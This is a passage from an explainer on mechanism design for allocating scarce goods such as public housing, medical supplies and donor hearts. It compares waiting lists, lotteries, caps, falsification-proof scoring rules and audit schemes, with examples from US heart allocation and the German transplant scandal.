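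Waldinger estimated preferences from waiting-list records in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Applicants were more likely to choose a development when its wait was unusually short. In *Spotlight*, Waldinger compares this to shoppers buying groceries on sale. About half of applicants preferred any development to their current situation, and they had much lower incomes than the rest. Another 15% would accept only three developments or fewer.

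Simulations of the city's system with and without choice gave these results:

| | Applicants choose | No choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average income of new tenants | $18,252 | $16,903 |
| Tenants in their first-choice development | 52% | 8% |

Removing choice also reduced the value of each flat to its tenant by more than 30%, a large loss for reaching households that are only $1,349 a year poorer on average. Giving priority to low-income applicants improved targeting without making matches much worse, so Waldinger recommends doing that first and removing choice only as a last resort. Los Angeles gave priority to higher-income applicants and allowed no choice, a combination that would be wrong for Cambridge no matter how much it cared about inequality.

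However, the simulations assume that nobody changes or hides income to gain priority. Waldinger had no data to test this assumption, but points out that households would have to keep up either tactic for years. If they can, removing choice has an advantage that the comparison leaves out, because it discourages people with good alternatives without asking anyone to report their income.

Arnosti and Shi (2019), in *How (Not) to Allocate Affordable Housing*, compared the waiting list in Providence with New York City's lotteries for affordable housing. They argue that the two should lead to similar results, with tenants often living far from work or family. Their 2020 paper, *Design of Lotteries and Wait-Lists for Affordable Housing Allocation*, explains why people accept flats that barely suit them under both systems. A winner who turns one down may never win again if each building holds its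 own lottery, and an applicant who turns one down loses priority if the waiting list penalises refusals.

The paper's remedy is to give each applicant one lottery number that counts for every building. Someone with a very good number can turn down a poor fit because the number will still be good next month. This is close to serial dictatorship in a random order. But it also makes applying more attractive to people with little need. An earlier version, *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists*, finds that when many eligible people have low need, better matching always worsens targeting. Arnosti and Shi think agencies can largely offset this by using observable facts to favour those most in need.

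How well people understand a rule matters too. Naik and Thakral used Camden's vacancies and a choice experiment with 587 social-housing residents to compare British bidding with a typical American list, where applicants lose their place if they refuse too many offers. If everyone chose rationally, the American rule was slightly better on average (worth £2,300 per applicant, against £2,150), but the British rule was better for the tenth of applicants with the highest priority. When applicants misjudged their chances, the British system did much worse because people wasted bids on homes they couldn't get, while the American system did almost as well as before. A council that uses bidding should therefore tell applicants how many points recent winners had.

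### Rewarding flexibility

A town can let applicants give up control over which home they get in return for a better overall chance of getting one. Tokarski analyses menus of this kind. For example, the town might offer a 20% chance of a flat in the north, a 20% chance of one in the south, or a 14% chance of each, which gives a 28% chance overall.

| Applicant | Value of north flat | Value of south flat | Value of 20% chance in north | Value of mixed option |
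|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman sleeping rough | 100 | 90 | 20 | 26.6 |
| Couple who want to live near friends | 60 | 10 | 12 | 9.8 |

The woman takes the mixed option and has a 28% chance of a home, while the couple keep their 20% chance in the north. Because nobody had to prove anything, this could help people in informal arrangements, such as a friend's spare room, who have no documents to show how insecure their housing is. In practice, a council could run a shorter waiting list for applicants who agree to accept any suitable flat.

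Some people who take the menu's mixed option end up in the flat they like less. In Tokarski's model, the menu is worthwhile only if flexibility is a strong enough sign of need to make up for this. If needier people are choosier, the town should offer only the single-area lotteries. Some needy people are choosy. For example, a woman escaping a violent partner may have to avoid half the town, and a wheelchair user cannot accept a third-floor flat without a lift. The definition of "suitable" therefore has to cover such cases, and the town will need evidence for them.

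### Capping requests

Relief agencies often distribute something divisible, such as masks or food, and have to ask recipients how much they need. During the COVID-19 pandemic the US Government Accountability Office reported concerns that states were requesting more supplies than they needed. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, study a simple response: give each recipient what it asks for, up to a cap announced in advance. A recipient that needs d gets

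x = min(d, C)

where C is the cap.

Suppose an agency has 120 boxes of masks for three clinics that need 20, 40 and 90. It could cut every request by the same percentage or cap each clinic at 60 boxes.

| Clinic's need | Equal cuts, all honest | Equal cuts, middle clinic asks for 55 | Equal cuts, all ask for the maximum | Cap of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 14.5 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | 32 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
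| 90 | 72 | 65.5 | 40 | 60 |

With equal cuts, the middle clinic gets everything it needs by asking for 55 boxes. Once the others do the same, requests carry no information and the largest clinic gets only 44% of what it needs. With the cap, the small and middle clinics get exactly what they ask for, and the largest gains nothing by asking for more than 60. But the largest clinic gets 67% of its need with the cap, compared with 80% under equal cuts if everyone had been honest.

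The cap works only because surplus masks are a nuisance. Salamat and colleagues assume that each unnecessary unit makes the recipient worse off by an amount α. If clinics could sell their spare masks, every clinic would ask for 60, and a cap would be useless for cash for the same reason.

In their model, the agency visits recipients in turn and cares about the share of each one's need that it meets. With two recipients, a cap is the best honest rule when α is small enough. When α is large, so that recipients strongly want to avoid surplus, a menu with a gap can be better. In one example with α = 10, the agency offers any amount up to 0.071 or exactly 0.176. Someone who needs 0.12 takes 0.071, because the larger amount would leave too much surplus, and the agency saves the difference for the next recipient. This raises the agency's fairness score from about 0.35 to 0.37, which is probably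 too little to justify such a confusing rule.

Ignoring exaggeration leads to a much larger loss than that. Across 1,440 simulated scenarios, the average loss peaked at 36 percentage points of the fairness score, when supplies were about 40% of expected need. The loss was smaller at either extreme because even big requests don't get much when there is very little to give out, and nobody needs to exaggerate when there is plenty.

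### Lotteries for close calls

A flat cannot be capped, so the town still has to choose between a household that scores 59 and one that scores 61. Ranking them treats the two-point difference as meaningful, but people's scores change so often between interviews that the order may already be largely a matter of luck. An open lottery at least gives both households a known chance. If scores are consistently slightly too low for some group, a strict cut-off shuts out the same kind of people every year, while a lottery lets some of them through.

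Using a lottery for some of the town's flats would only slightly lower the average need of those housed. Under strict ranking, that average was 80. If the town instead housed the 30 households above 70 and drew lots for the last ten flats among the 20 households between 50 and 70, the expected average would be 78.75.

The usual objection to lotteries is that they ignore known differences in need. A household with a need of 69 could lose to one with a need of 51, even though the first is clearly worse off. The town can meet most of this objection by weighting the lottery so that the chance of a flat rises steadily from zero at a score of 50 to certainty at 70. The household at 69 then has a 95% chance and the one at 51 has 5%. The average need of those housed is about 79.6, less than half a point below the average under strict ranking.

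Weighting also changes how much a household gains by lying. Under strict ranking, a household at 58 that adds three false points goes from no chance of a flat to a certain one. In the weighted lottery, the same lie raises its chance from 40% to 55%. But households at 52 or 68, which had little reason to add three points under strict ranking, now gain a little by doing so.

The lottery band should be about as wide as the score's usual error. If two assessments of the same household typically differ by ten points, a band from 50 to 70 is reasonable. If they differ by one point, a band that wide would discard real information about who is worse off.

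## Designing scores that are not worth gaming

The United States ranks adults waiting for a heart in six tiers. Since October 2018, a patient's tier has depended largely on their treatment, because the sickest patients tend to need the most aggressive treatment. A balloon pump puts a patient in Status 2, the second-highest tier. The pump is a catheter that inflates and deflates in the body's main artery to help the heart move blood. A patient on high-dose intravenous heart drugs is usually in Status 3, and one who is stable on a long-term implanted pump is in Status 4.

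Doctors choose the treatment, so they can influence a patient's tier. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) reviews a study in which the share of transplant recipients who had waited on a balloon pump rose from 7.0% to 24.9% after the tiers changed. It also cites Parker and colleagues, who found that patients' characteristics alone did not explain how candidates were spread across the new tiers.

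Part of the rise in pumps would have happened even if no doctor had changed a treatment, because patients with pumps now received hearts sooner. A comparison between hospitals is better evidence of whether doctors changed treatments. *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* tracked patients admitted with sudden, severe heart failure. The share who received a temporary device of any kind rose from 25% to 43% at transplant centres, but did not change at hospitals that do no transplants and so had no place on the list to gain.

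Carmack (2023), in *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, recounts that doctors and others predicted this response in 2016, when the tiers were still a proposal. The transplant network tightened the medical criteria for pumps but kept them in Status 2, because at the time pump patients died on the waiting list about as often as others in that tier. Once pumps earned priority, they became a less reliable sign of urgency. After the change, pump patients made up 45% of new Status 2 listings, and their death rate was closer to that of Status 3.

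### Gaming or advocacy

Many transplant doctors object to the word "gaming". Khazanie and Drazner (2019), in *The Blurred Line Between Gaming and Patient Advocacy*, describe a patient with dangerously weak circulation. Some physicians would insert a balloon pump, which earns Status 2, and others would start drugs, which earns Status 3. Both choices are medically defensible. A doctor's first duty is to their own patient, and reading the rules strictly puts that patient behind the patients of less strict colleagues. Khazanie and Drazner also acknowledge that hospitals face financial and reputational pressure to do more transplants. They reject both "gaming" and "advocacy" as labels.

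Gaming, as defined earlier, is effort that changes a score without changing the need behind it, so it does not require bad intent. A well-meaning doctor who inserts a pump for the sake of the listing is gaming the score, at some risk to the patient. Anagnostides and colleagues note that the pump can reduce blood flow to the abdominal organs and that longer use is associated with more bleeding.

The other defence of the 2018 system is that fewer urgent patients now die waiting. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* (Quader, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that deaths in the most urgent group fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years of waiting. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (White, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers urgent patients who were not on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. The share of these patients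 who died or deteriorated within a year of listing fell from 19% before the change to 7% after it, and survival three years after transplant stayed about the same.

If healthier patients enter the urgent tiers, that percentage falls even if nobody's care improves. But the number of patients who died or deteriorated also fell, from 686 to 385 between two four-year periods, while the urgent group grew from 3,619 to 5,221, so the addition of healthier patients can't explain the whole improvement. The improvement is good evidence for the reform as a whole, but weak evidence for giving patients with pumps Status 2, because the same reform also began offering hearts to urgent patients up to 500 nautical miles away.

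The network considered moving the pump down to Status 3 but decided against it because the pump is cheap, easy to insert and the best treatment for some patients in real danger. Instead, except in emergencies, hospitals must show that heart drugs failed before a pump can qualify a patient for Status 2. Every 14 days they must also show that they tried and failed to wean the patient off the pump. The rule also covers other pumps inserted by catheter, so that doctors can't avoid it by switching devices. It leaves out devices that require major surgery because the committee thought they were too invasive for anyone to use just to gain priority.

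Carmack reports that 65% to 83% of the pump listings from 2018 to 2021 would have failed the new test. These figures may be too high, because hospitals had less reason to record drug treatment when priority did not depend on it. According to the annual heart report from OPTN/SRTR, the network and its statistical registry, the test took effect in September 2025, nine years after the first warnings.

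### False records in Germany

Khazanie and Drazner contrast hearts with livers and lungs, whose scores rely mostly on laboratory results. Laboratory results make it harder to gain priority through a choice of treatment, but a doctor can still falsify them. Zeier recounts how the German public learned in 2012 that a hospital in Göttingen had manipulated the charts of 25 liver patients. According to BioEdge, the most common method was to report kidney problems that the patient did not have. Kidney function counts towards the MELD score because failing livers often damage the kidneys. The BMJ reported further cases in Regensburg and Munich, and in Leipzig, where 38 liver patients had moved up the list because of false data.

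The scandal may have reduced the supply of organs for everyone. Schulz reports that the number of German donors fell by about a third, from 1,296 in 2010 to 877 in 2015. Officials at the foundation that coordinates donation mostly blamed the fraud. But donor numbers were already falling before the story broke, and surveys afterwards found no general loss of support for transplants. The scandal probably did some harm, but we can't tell how much from the national totals.

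Prosecutors wanted the Göttingen surgeon to serve eight years in prison and never practise again, but the trial court acquitted him. DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers* explains that the judges disapproved of his conduct but held that it was not punishable under the law at the time. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. By then, DW reports, parliament had tightened the monitoring of hospitals and the penalties for falsifying data, and politicians of all parties had agreed to stop rewarding doctors for doing many transplants.

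### What a false point costs

A designer can try to predict such responses before launching a score, a problem computer scientists call strategic classification. The designer announces a rule, and each applicant decides whether to change what the system sees. A common approach is to retrain the model on the altered data, let people respond again, and repeat until the results stop changing. This can restore some accuracy, but people still have to spend effort altering their data.

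*Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) models how applicants choose what score to show, using "falsification" for both lying and gaming. An applicant whose true score is s can show a score of t at a cost c(t|s), which covers effort, money, discomfort about lying and expected penalties. In Göttingen, the legal part of this cost was close to zero. If the good is worth 1 and α(t) is the chance of receiving it with a score of t, the applicant picks the t that maximizes α(t) − c(t|s).

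In the town with 100 households and 40 flats, suppose that a household loses one-fortieth of what a flat is worth to it for each false point it adds to its score. A household that adds 20 points then loses half of that value. The town sets a cut-off at 60 and holds a lottery among all households that show at least that score.

Households just below 60 will inflate their scores, because a few points are cheap and a flat is valuable. As more of them do so, the chance of winning falls, until the next household down finds that inflating is no longer worthwhile. For that household, the cost of reaching 60 equals the chance of a flat:

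(60 − s) / 40 = 40 / (100 − s)

The left side is the cost, and the right side is the 40 flats divided among the 100 − s households with true scores above s. The solution is s ≈ 35. About 65 households claim a score of at least 60, and each has a 62% chance of getting a flat. The average need of those housed falls from 80 to about 68. The roughly 25 households that inflate their scores also put in effort worth about 7.6 flats in total.

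The town could respond by raising the cut-off to 100. A household with a true score of s then has to spend (100 − s)/40 to qualify, which is worthwhile only if s is above 60. So the 40 neediest households get the flats, and their average need is back at 80. But nearly all of them have to inflate their scores, because even a household at 90 gets nothing if it answers honestly, and together they spend the equivalent of 20 flats doing so.

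Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when larger falsifications bring economies of scale, a planner who cares only about who gets the good does best with this kind of rule, which relies on deserving applicants to inflate their scores. Many real applicants would refuse or fail to do so. People in the greatest hardship may also find it hardest to inflate their scores, whereas the calculation for the town assumes that it is equally hard for everyone.

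### A rule that makes honesty pay

A rule is falsification-proof if, for every true score s and every other score t,

α(t) − α(s) ≤ c(t|s)

Showing a different score must never improve an applicant's chances enough to be worth the effort or expense. A sharp cut-off breaks this condition, because one false point can take a household from no chance of a flat to a guaranteed one.

In the town, the cost of raising a score from s to t is (t − s)/40, so the chance of a flat can rise by at most 2.5 percentage points for each point of score. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that when the cost per point is constant, the best falsification-proof rule is a straight line that rises as steeply as this limit allows. Here the chance rises from 0 at a score of 40 to 1 at a score of 80. The 40 households with scores between 40 and 80 have an average chance of one half, so they receive 20 flats, and the 20 households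 above 80 receive the rest.

To check the condition, take a household with a score of 55, whose chance of a flat is 37.5%. If it claims 75, its chance rises to 87.5%, a gain worth half a flat. The burden of adding the 20 points is also equivalent to half a flat, so the household has no reason to inflate its score.

| Rule | Average need of those housed | Households that inflate | Total cost of inflating, in flats |
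|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 60 | 68 | 25 | 7.6 |
| Cut-off at 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Chance rising from 40 to 80 | 78 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the cut-off at 100, the sloping rule gives up less than two points of average need and saves effort worth 20 flats. It also leaves no household worse off. A household at 80, for instance, gets its flat without effort instead of spending effort worth half the flat's value to qualify. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that applicants at every score do at least as well under the best falsification-proof rule as under the rule that is best for targeting alone, provided that large falsifications take no more effort per point than small ones.

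The burden of encouraging honesty this way falls on people near the old cut-off. A household with a score of 60 has only an even chance of a flat. On average, five of the 40 neediest households miss out, and their flats go to five households with scores between 40 and 60. The town would have to explain to a family at 75 why it didn't get a flat when a couple at 45 did.

A narrower lottery would reduce these errors but would again give applicants a reason to inflate their scores. Under the weighted lottery from 50 to 70 in the previous section, each false point raises a household's chance by five percentage points, while the household gives up the equivalent of only 2.5% of a flat to get it. That lottery is wide enough to allow for ordinary measurement error but too steep to discourage gaming.

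### When inflating is cheap or uneven

If false points became half as hard to get, the slope would have to run from 20 to 100, and the average need of those housed would fall from 78 to 73. A household at 30 would go from no chance of a flat to a 12.5% chance, and a household at 80 from a guaranteed flat to a 75% chance. Easier gaming therefore harms the neediest even under a rule that nobody games. Anything that makes false points harder to get or riskier to claim, such as random audits with penalties, lets the town use a steeper slope.

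Cheating is also easier for some households than for others. A household with a cousin in the housing office may find it half as hard to gain a false point as its neighbour does. To remove the temptation for everyone, the town would have to set the slope low enough to deter the cousin's relatives, which would make the rule less responsive to need for all the other households. It may be better to keep the cousin away from the files and accept that a few people will cheat.

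How the cost of a lie grows with its size matters just as much. Suppose that inflating a score by x points costs (x/40)² flats, so that 40 false points still cost a whole flat but one false point costs only 1/1600 of a flat. The condition must hold for every small step, so as the score rises from 40 to 80 in forty one-point steps, the chance of a flat can rise by no more than 40/1600, or 2.5 percentage points. Smaller steps push this limit towards zero. The only falsification-proof rule is then to ignore the score and hold a plain lottery, whose winners have an average need of just 50. A town in this position should tolerate small exaggerations, because preventing them would do far more harm than they do.

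An adviser might instead charge a large fee to open a file and little for each extra point. Small lies are then not worth the fee, so the town can let the chance of a flat rise steeply close to 60 and more gently further away. This S-shaped rule is closer to a clean cut-off than a straight line is. In one illustration by Perez-Richet and Skreta, making the rule falsification-proof reduces the value of the allocation by 6.25% and raises applicants' welfare by 144%, compared with the best rule for targeting alone. These figures assume a particular cost curve and come from the point where the benefit is greatest.

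Li and Qiu ask what an agency should do if it will tolerate some inflation. They give weight both to need and to what applicants gain after their costs. When there are many applicants and a good share of them can be served, as in public housing, the best rule randomises around the cut-off just enough to remove any reason to inflate there. Above that band it ranks applicants strictly, and some households still inflate, but less than under a sharp cut-off. In this model, the agency should either remove the incentive to inflate completely within any given range of scores or rank people strictly there and accept the waste.

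Li and Qiu find that when thousands of applicants compete for one flat, the best rule is almost the same as giving it to the highest scorer, except that it holds a lottery among the few at the very top. Without the lottery, those few would put great effort into beating rivals who are nearly as deserving. The lottery avoids most of that effort, and the flat still goes to someone with nearly the greatest need. This benefit does not fade as the number of applicants grows. They also point to evidence from Turkey that assigning college places at random to lower-scoring students would reduce stress for students in general.

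### Measuring the cost in Kenya

All these rules require an estimate of c, and few agencies have one. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight designed a field experiment in Kenya to measure it, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them based on that data, much as a digital lender might use it to decide on a loan.

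The researchers first offered people money to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to change. They then fitted a scoring formula that based each habit's weight on both how well it predicted the outcome and how hard it was to fake. This formula outperformed one from standard machine learning when people had a reason to manipulate their behaviour. It was also designed to keep working when everyone knew the weights.

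This is the most direct evidence that designers can measure how hard it is to game a score and build that into the score. But the stakes were small, and a person who won't change their calling habits for a modest payment might do so for a home. The town could run a similar test on its own questions, but it should treat the results as a guide to which answers are easiest to fake, not as a measure of how far a desperate family would go.

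### Dropping inputs, smoothing tiers and hiding the formula

Anagnostides and colleagues recommend relying less on facts that hospitals can manipulate, such as the choice of device and time on the waiting list. They suggest using causal analysis to find the facts that make a patient's condition more urgent. Relying less on an input would help most where it adds little to the score's accuracy. In Allegheny County, for example, auditors retrained the child-welfare score without several contested inputs and found that it lost almost no accuracy. An agency can run the same test on each input it suspects people of gaming.

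Dropping an input that carries information can harm patients, as the balloon pump shows. Some patients on pumps are close to death, and a score that ignored pumps would rank them too low unless other measurements revealed the danger. When the network designed the 2018 tiers, it considered a heart score like those for livers and lungs. According to James and Smith, it abandoned this because the work would take too long and devices were changing too fast to model. Khazanie and Drazner add that people involved thought the data inadequate. Requiring proof that drugs had failed was a compromise that kept the pump as evidence but made that evidence harder to produce. It also added paperwork and delayed some patients who would have needed the pump anyway.

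Continuous distribution, the points system planned for hearts, would smooth out the jumps in priority between tiers. But a patient either has a pump or does not, so if having one earns a block of points, using a pump would still raise the patient's priority sharply. Smoothing works better for measurements that vary by degrees, such as blood pressure. It also spreads the temptation to game the score, because any patient could gain a little from a slightly worse reading, whereas under tiers only those near an edge could gain.

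Secrecy works by making people waste effort. Suppose a household knows that one of four answers on the form is worth 20 points but not which one. Faking a single answer has a one-in-four chance of working, and faking all four takes four times the effort. So while the secret lasts, the town could use a rule four times as steep, with the chance of a flat rising from 0 at 55 points to 1 at 65. If the formula leaks, faking each point will still take effort worth only one-fortieth of a flat but will raise a household's chance of getting one by ten percentage points.

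A secret formula is likely to leak because many people handle the scores. Colombian officials learned their country's formula and used it, though Indonesia's secret formula seems to have held up better. Even without a leak, a caseworker who sees two hundred results a year can work out roughly what earns points, so secrecy gives people with experienced helpers an advantage over a family applying once on its own. Secrecy is barely an option for heart transplants, since the hospitals that might game the rules have to know them to list patients correctly.

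Secrecy also takes away an applicant's best chance of finding a mistake. If a family can see that the town has recorded two children instead of three, and how many points a third child adds, it knows that the error matters and can ask for a correction. The town could publish the factors and each family's recorded answers while withholding the exact weights, but the family would then not know whether an error had lost it a flat. Publishing everything is safer if extra points raise an applicant's odds in the lottery too little to make gaming the score worthwhile. The town should therefore assume that every applicant knows the formula when it decides how much the odds rise with each point.

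## Checking claims with audits and penalties

Audits, such as a home visit or a call to the landlord, make false claims riskier, which lets the town rank applicants more strictly by need. Checking all hundred would be slow and intrusive, so the town needs to know how few checks will keep people honest. Economists call this problem costly verification. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) traces it to Townsend's 1979 work on loans, in which a lender must pay to find out what a borrower really earned.

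### How many claims to check

Suppose a false claim gains a household B, and a household caught lying gets nothing and loses a further P, such as a fine. If the town audits a share a of claims, lying doesn't pay when

(1 − a)B − aP ≤ 0, which means a ≥ B / (B + P)

If P is three times B, the town has to audit 25% of claims. If P is zero, it has to audit all of them.

Few housing applicants could pay a fine worth three times as much as a flat, so refusing the flat may be the only penalty available. The town can still deter lying without auditing every claim if applicants who honestly report low need have some chance q of getting a flat, because a liar who is caught loses that chance. If the town audits a fraction a of high-need claims and grants all those it doesn't find false, an applicant with low need gets a flat with probability 1 − a by lying and q by being honest. Lying therefore gives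 no advantage when a ≥ 1 − q. If q is 40%, the town has to audit at least 60% of high-need claims.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, derive a formula that covers both cases:

a = (p − q) / (1 + F)

Here p is the chance that someone who claims high need gets a flat, F is the further penalty as a multiple of the flat's value, and a is the chance that a high claimant is both in line for a flat and audited. The town could apply the formula by giving the 40 households with needs above 60 the same chance of a flat and everyone else a lower chance.

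| Chance of a flat below 60 | Chance of a flat above 60 | Audits if refusal is the only penalty | Audits if F = 3 | Average need of those housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| 10% | 85% | 30 | 7.5 | 72.5 |
| 20% | 70% | 20 | 5 | 65 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Leaving less needy households some chance of winning reduces the number of audits needed, because they have more to lose by lying and less to gain, since a high claim wins less often. But going from the first row to the second saves only ten audits and sends six flats to households with an average need of 30 instead of 80. That might make sense for food parcels, but for flats, a town that can afford 40 home visits should make them.

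The town also can't limit the 10% chance to households just below 60. An audit detects big and small lies equally well, so a household with a need of 5 gains as much by claiming 90 as one with a need of 55 does. Both therefore need the same 10% chance as a reason to be honest.

If the agency can divide the good, its division rule affects how many audits it needs. Suppose two clinics share 100 boxes of masks, each needs either 40 or 80, and either could sell spare boxes. One clinic needs 80 and says so, and the other needs 40. If the agency divides the boxes in proportion to claims, the smaller clinic gets 33 by being honest and 50 by claiming 80. If the agency instead fills each claim up to a common cap, set so that all the boxes are used, the smaller clinic gets 40 by being honest and still gets 50 by lying. If a clinic caught lying forfeits everything, the agency has to audit a third of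 high claims in this situation under proportional division, but only a fifth under the capped rule. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) proves that, when claims can take only two values and audits are perfect, the capped rule keeps everyone honest with the fewest expected audits.

### One flat and a favourite

Ben-Porath and colleagues also found the best rule for giving a single good to one of several claimants when each check is costly and the only penalty for a false report is refusal. The agency names a favourite in advance and sets a threshold. If all the other claimants report needs below the threshold, the favourite gets the good without any checks. If any of them reports a need above it, the agency checks whoever reported the highest need, who may be the favourite, and gives them the good if the report is true.

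When every check costs the same amount c, the threshold t* solves

E[t] = E[max(t, t*)] − c

where t is the favourite's need. The left side is what the agency expects if it gives the good to the favourite unchecked. The right side is what it expects if it pays for a check and serves the needier of the favourite and a rival with need t*. If needs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a check costs as much as 8 points of need, the threshold is 40, because both sides then equal 50.

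No one loses by reporting honestly under this rule. A rival can't win without passing a check. The favourite's report matters only once a rival has passed the threshold, and then the favourite can't win without passing a check either.

This rule avoids a check 40% of the time with one rival, but only about once in 3,800 allocations with nine, so for a popular flat it amounts to checking the top claimant. Having a favourite is therefore most useful where few claimants compete, such as when two towns both want a new hospital.

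If the claimants look alike beforehand, the agency can choose the favourite by lot and lose nothing, which makes naming a favourite seem less unfair. The rule causes more trouble when claimants differ, because it tends to favour those who are expensive to check. A household might therefore do better if it lost its papers, and Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that the rule gives everybody a reason to become harder to check.

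*Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) finds that favourite rules can still be optimal for an agency that doesn't know exactly how needs vary and plans for the worst case. But when the agency can make only a limited number of checks, *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) finds that the best rule makes honesty each claimant's best choice on average, but not for every possible set of reports from the others.

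### When a liar keeps part of the prize

Sometimes the truth comes out only after a household has moved in. Suppose the town grants two-year tenancies, discovers every lie after six months, and evicts the liars. A liar then keeps a quarter of what the flat is worth. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study this situation. If the agency can take back a share c of the prize, honesty requires

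g(low) ≥ (1 − c) · g(high)

where g is the chance of winning for an applicant who reports low or high need. With c at 75%, the lowest claim must have at least a quarter of the chance of the highest.

When there are enough applicants, the best rule works like a lottery with two different odds. In the town, households with a need above about 67 get an 80% chance of a flat and everybody else gets 20%. A low-need household that lies has an 80% chance of keeping a quarter of the flat's value, which is worth the same as the 20% chance it gets by telling the truth. The average need of those housed is 67, compared with 80 under honest ranking and 50 under a plain lottery. Even if the town discovers every lie at no cost, discovering them six months late loses 13 of the 30 points that honest ranking would gain over a plain lottery.

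Having more applicants doesn't solve this. If a hundred households competed for one flat, the neediest would have a need of about 99, but with the same penalty, the household chosen by the best rule would still have a need of only 67 on average. As the number of applicants grows, an honest low-need household's chance of getting the flat shrinks, so the agency has to lower the neediest household's chance as well.

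The share c also accounts for weak enforcement. If courts overturn half of all evictions, the town recovers half as much on average, so it has good reason to check claims before handing over the keys.

### Audits when the same claimants return

If claimants come back repeatedly, an agency can punish a lie by refusing future requests. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk mention a supplier that made about $106,000 by tampering with more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria and lost the right to further contracts as a result.

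*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies how many audits an agency needs if its only punishment is permanent exclusion and it starts out knowing nothing about how needs are distributed. In the model, the agency audits a winner after the allocation and excludes anyone it catches exaggerating, but cannot take the good back.

Suppose an agency sends a mobile clinic each week to whichever of five charities reports the greatest need on a scale from 0 to 1. If needs are spread evenly over the scale and every charity is honest, each gains an average of 1/6 per week. A charity can gain at most 1 by lying. If it is caught and excluded with k weeks left, it loses an average of k/6, so an audit chance of 6/k is roughly enough to deter it. That chance is 10% with 60 weeks left and 50% with 12 weeks left. In the last six weeks the agency audits every time,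 and even that may not deter a charity, because it would lose so little by being excluded.

This schedule requires about 23 audits over 100 weeks and only about 37 over 1,000 weeks, because claimants have more to lose from being caught when many weeks remain, so fewer audits are needed to deter false claims. A fixed audit rate of 10% would require about 100 audits over 1,000 weeks and would still be too low for the last 60 weeks.

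The agency doesn't know the figure of 1/6, so it has to estimate each charity's prospects from how often it wins. Charities could distort the estimate, but Dai and colleagues' design lets them object to it. If the agency overestimates how often a charity should win, it audits that charity too rarely, and the others have reason to complain. If it underestimates, the charity complains that it is audited too often. With K claimants, the total loss from misallocation is at most K², however long the programme lasts, and the number of audits grows only with the logarithm of its length.

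The guarantee is less useful for programmes of ordinary length, because the rule multiplies the audit chance by a large safety factor to allow for errors in the estimates. With five equal charities, it would audit every winner whenever fewer than 520 weeks remained, so a weekly programme shorter than ten years would audit every allocation.

Exclusion also suits organisations better than families. Hospitals apply repeatedly, but most families apply for a home only once, and permanently refusing a homeless family would defeat the programme's purpose. Anagnostides and colleagues propose random audits of US heart listings, with a penalty when a board finds that a patient's device was not clinically justified, though they warn that badly designed audits could have unintended effects. For example, barring a hospital from the list would punish its other patients.

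### When to check people in a queue

Most housing applicants wait, so an agency also has to decide when to check them. *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers* (Chen and Li, 2026) models a queue in which applicants and homes arrive at random. The agency admits people based on their claims, offers each new home to the applicant with the highest claimed need, and checks the claim only then, because an earlier check might be wasted on someone whom needier applicants later displace. People turned away from this queue have no chance of a home, so, in line with the 1 − q rule, the agency has to check everyone it houses.

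The queue also has a maximum length. Newcomers need a stronger claim to join as it grows, and once it is full, a needier newcomer replaces the person with the lowest claim. Suppose the highest possible need is 100 points, each check counts as a loss of 10, each month a household waits counts as a loss of 5, and two homes become available a month. By Chen and Li's formula, the list should then never exceed 37 households. The claim required to join also rises with the loss from each check, so a slow verification office can keep people off the list who would otherwise qualify.

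In practice, late checks can also catch changes in a household's circumstances during the wait. But Chen and Li assume that checks are instant and perfect and that waiting places no burden on the applicant. A real family might wait two years and then lose its offer over a missing document, while the flat stands empty during the dispute. The town could avoid much of this by asking for basic documents when people join the list and doing the full check when they near the top.

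### When the audit is wrong

Real audits miss some lies, but the calculations so far assume they catch every one. If audits catch only 80% of lies, the required audit rate with P at three times B rises from 25% to 31%. If refusal is the only penalty and honest low-need applicants have no other chance of a flat, even auditing everyone wouldn't deter lying, since a liar would still get a flat a fifth of the time.

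Audits also lead to fines for some honest people. Suppose a cash programme pays families up to £10,000, audits 25% of claims, and fines anyone found to have lied £30,000. If auditors wrongly find a lie in 5% of the honest claims they check, an honest claimant has a 1.25% chance of losing the grant and owing £30,000. This risk costs a family entitled to the full grant £500 on average, so claiming is still worthwhile. But an honest family entitled to less than about £380 does better not to apply. A family entitled to £300, for example, would receive £296 on average from claiming and lose £375 in wrongful fines.

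A higher fine lets the agency audit fewer claims but makes each mistake more damaging. With a fine of £190,000, the agency needs to audit only 5% of claims. The average loss to a family entitled to the full grant is still £500, but one honest family in 400 is fined £190,000, instead of one in 80 being fined £30,000. People with no savings have good reason to fear the rarer, ruinous fine more, as do people who have heard about the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

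As deterrence reduces lying, a larger share of the people the agency punishes are innocent, and if nobody lied, all of them would be. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are false. Auditing a random quarter of the claims would catch about 50 liars, even if the audits detected every false claim they examined, and would wrongly punish about 120 honest families.

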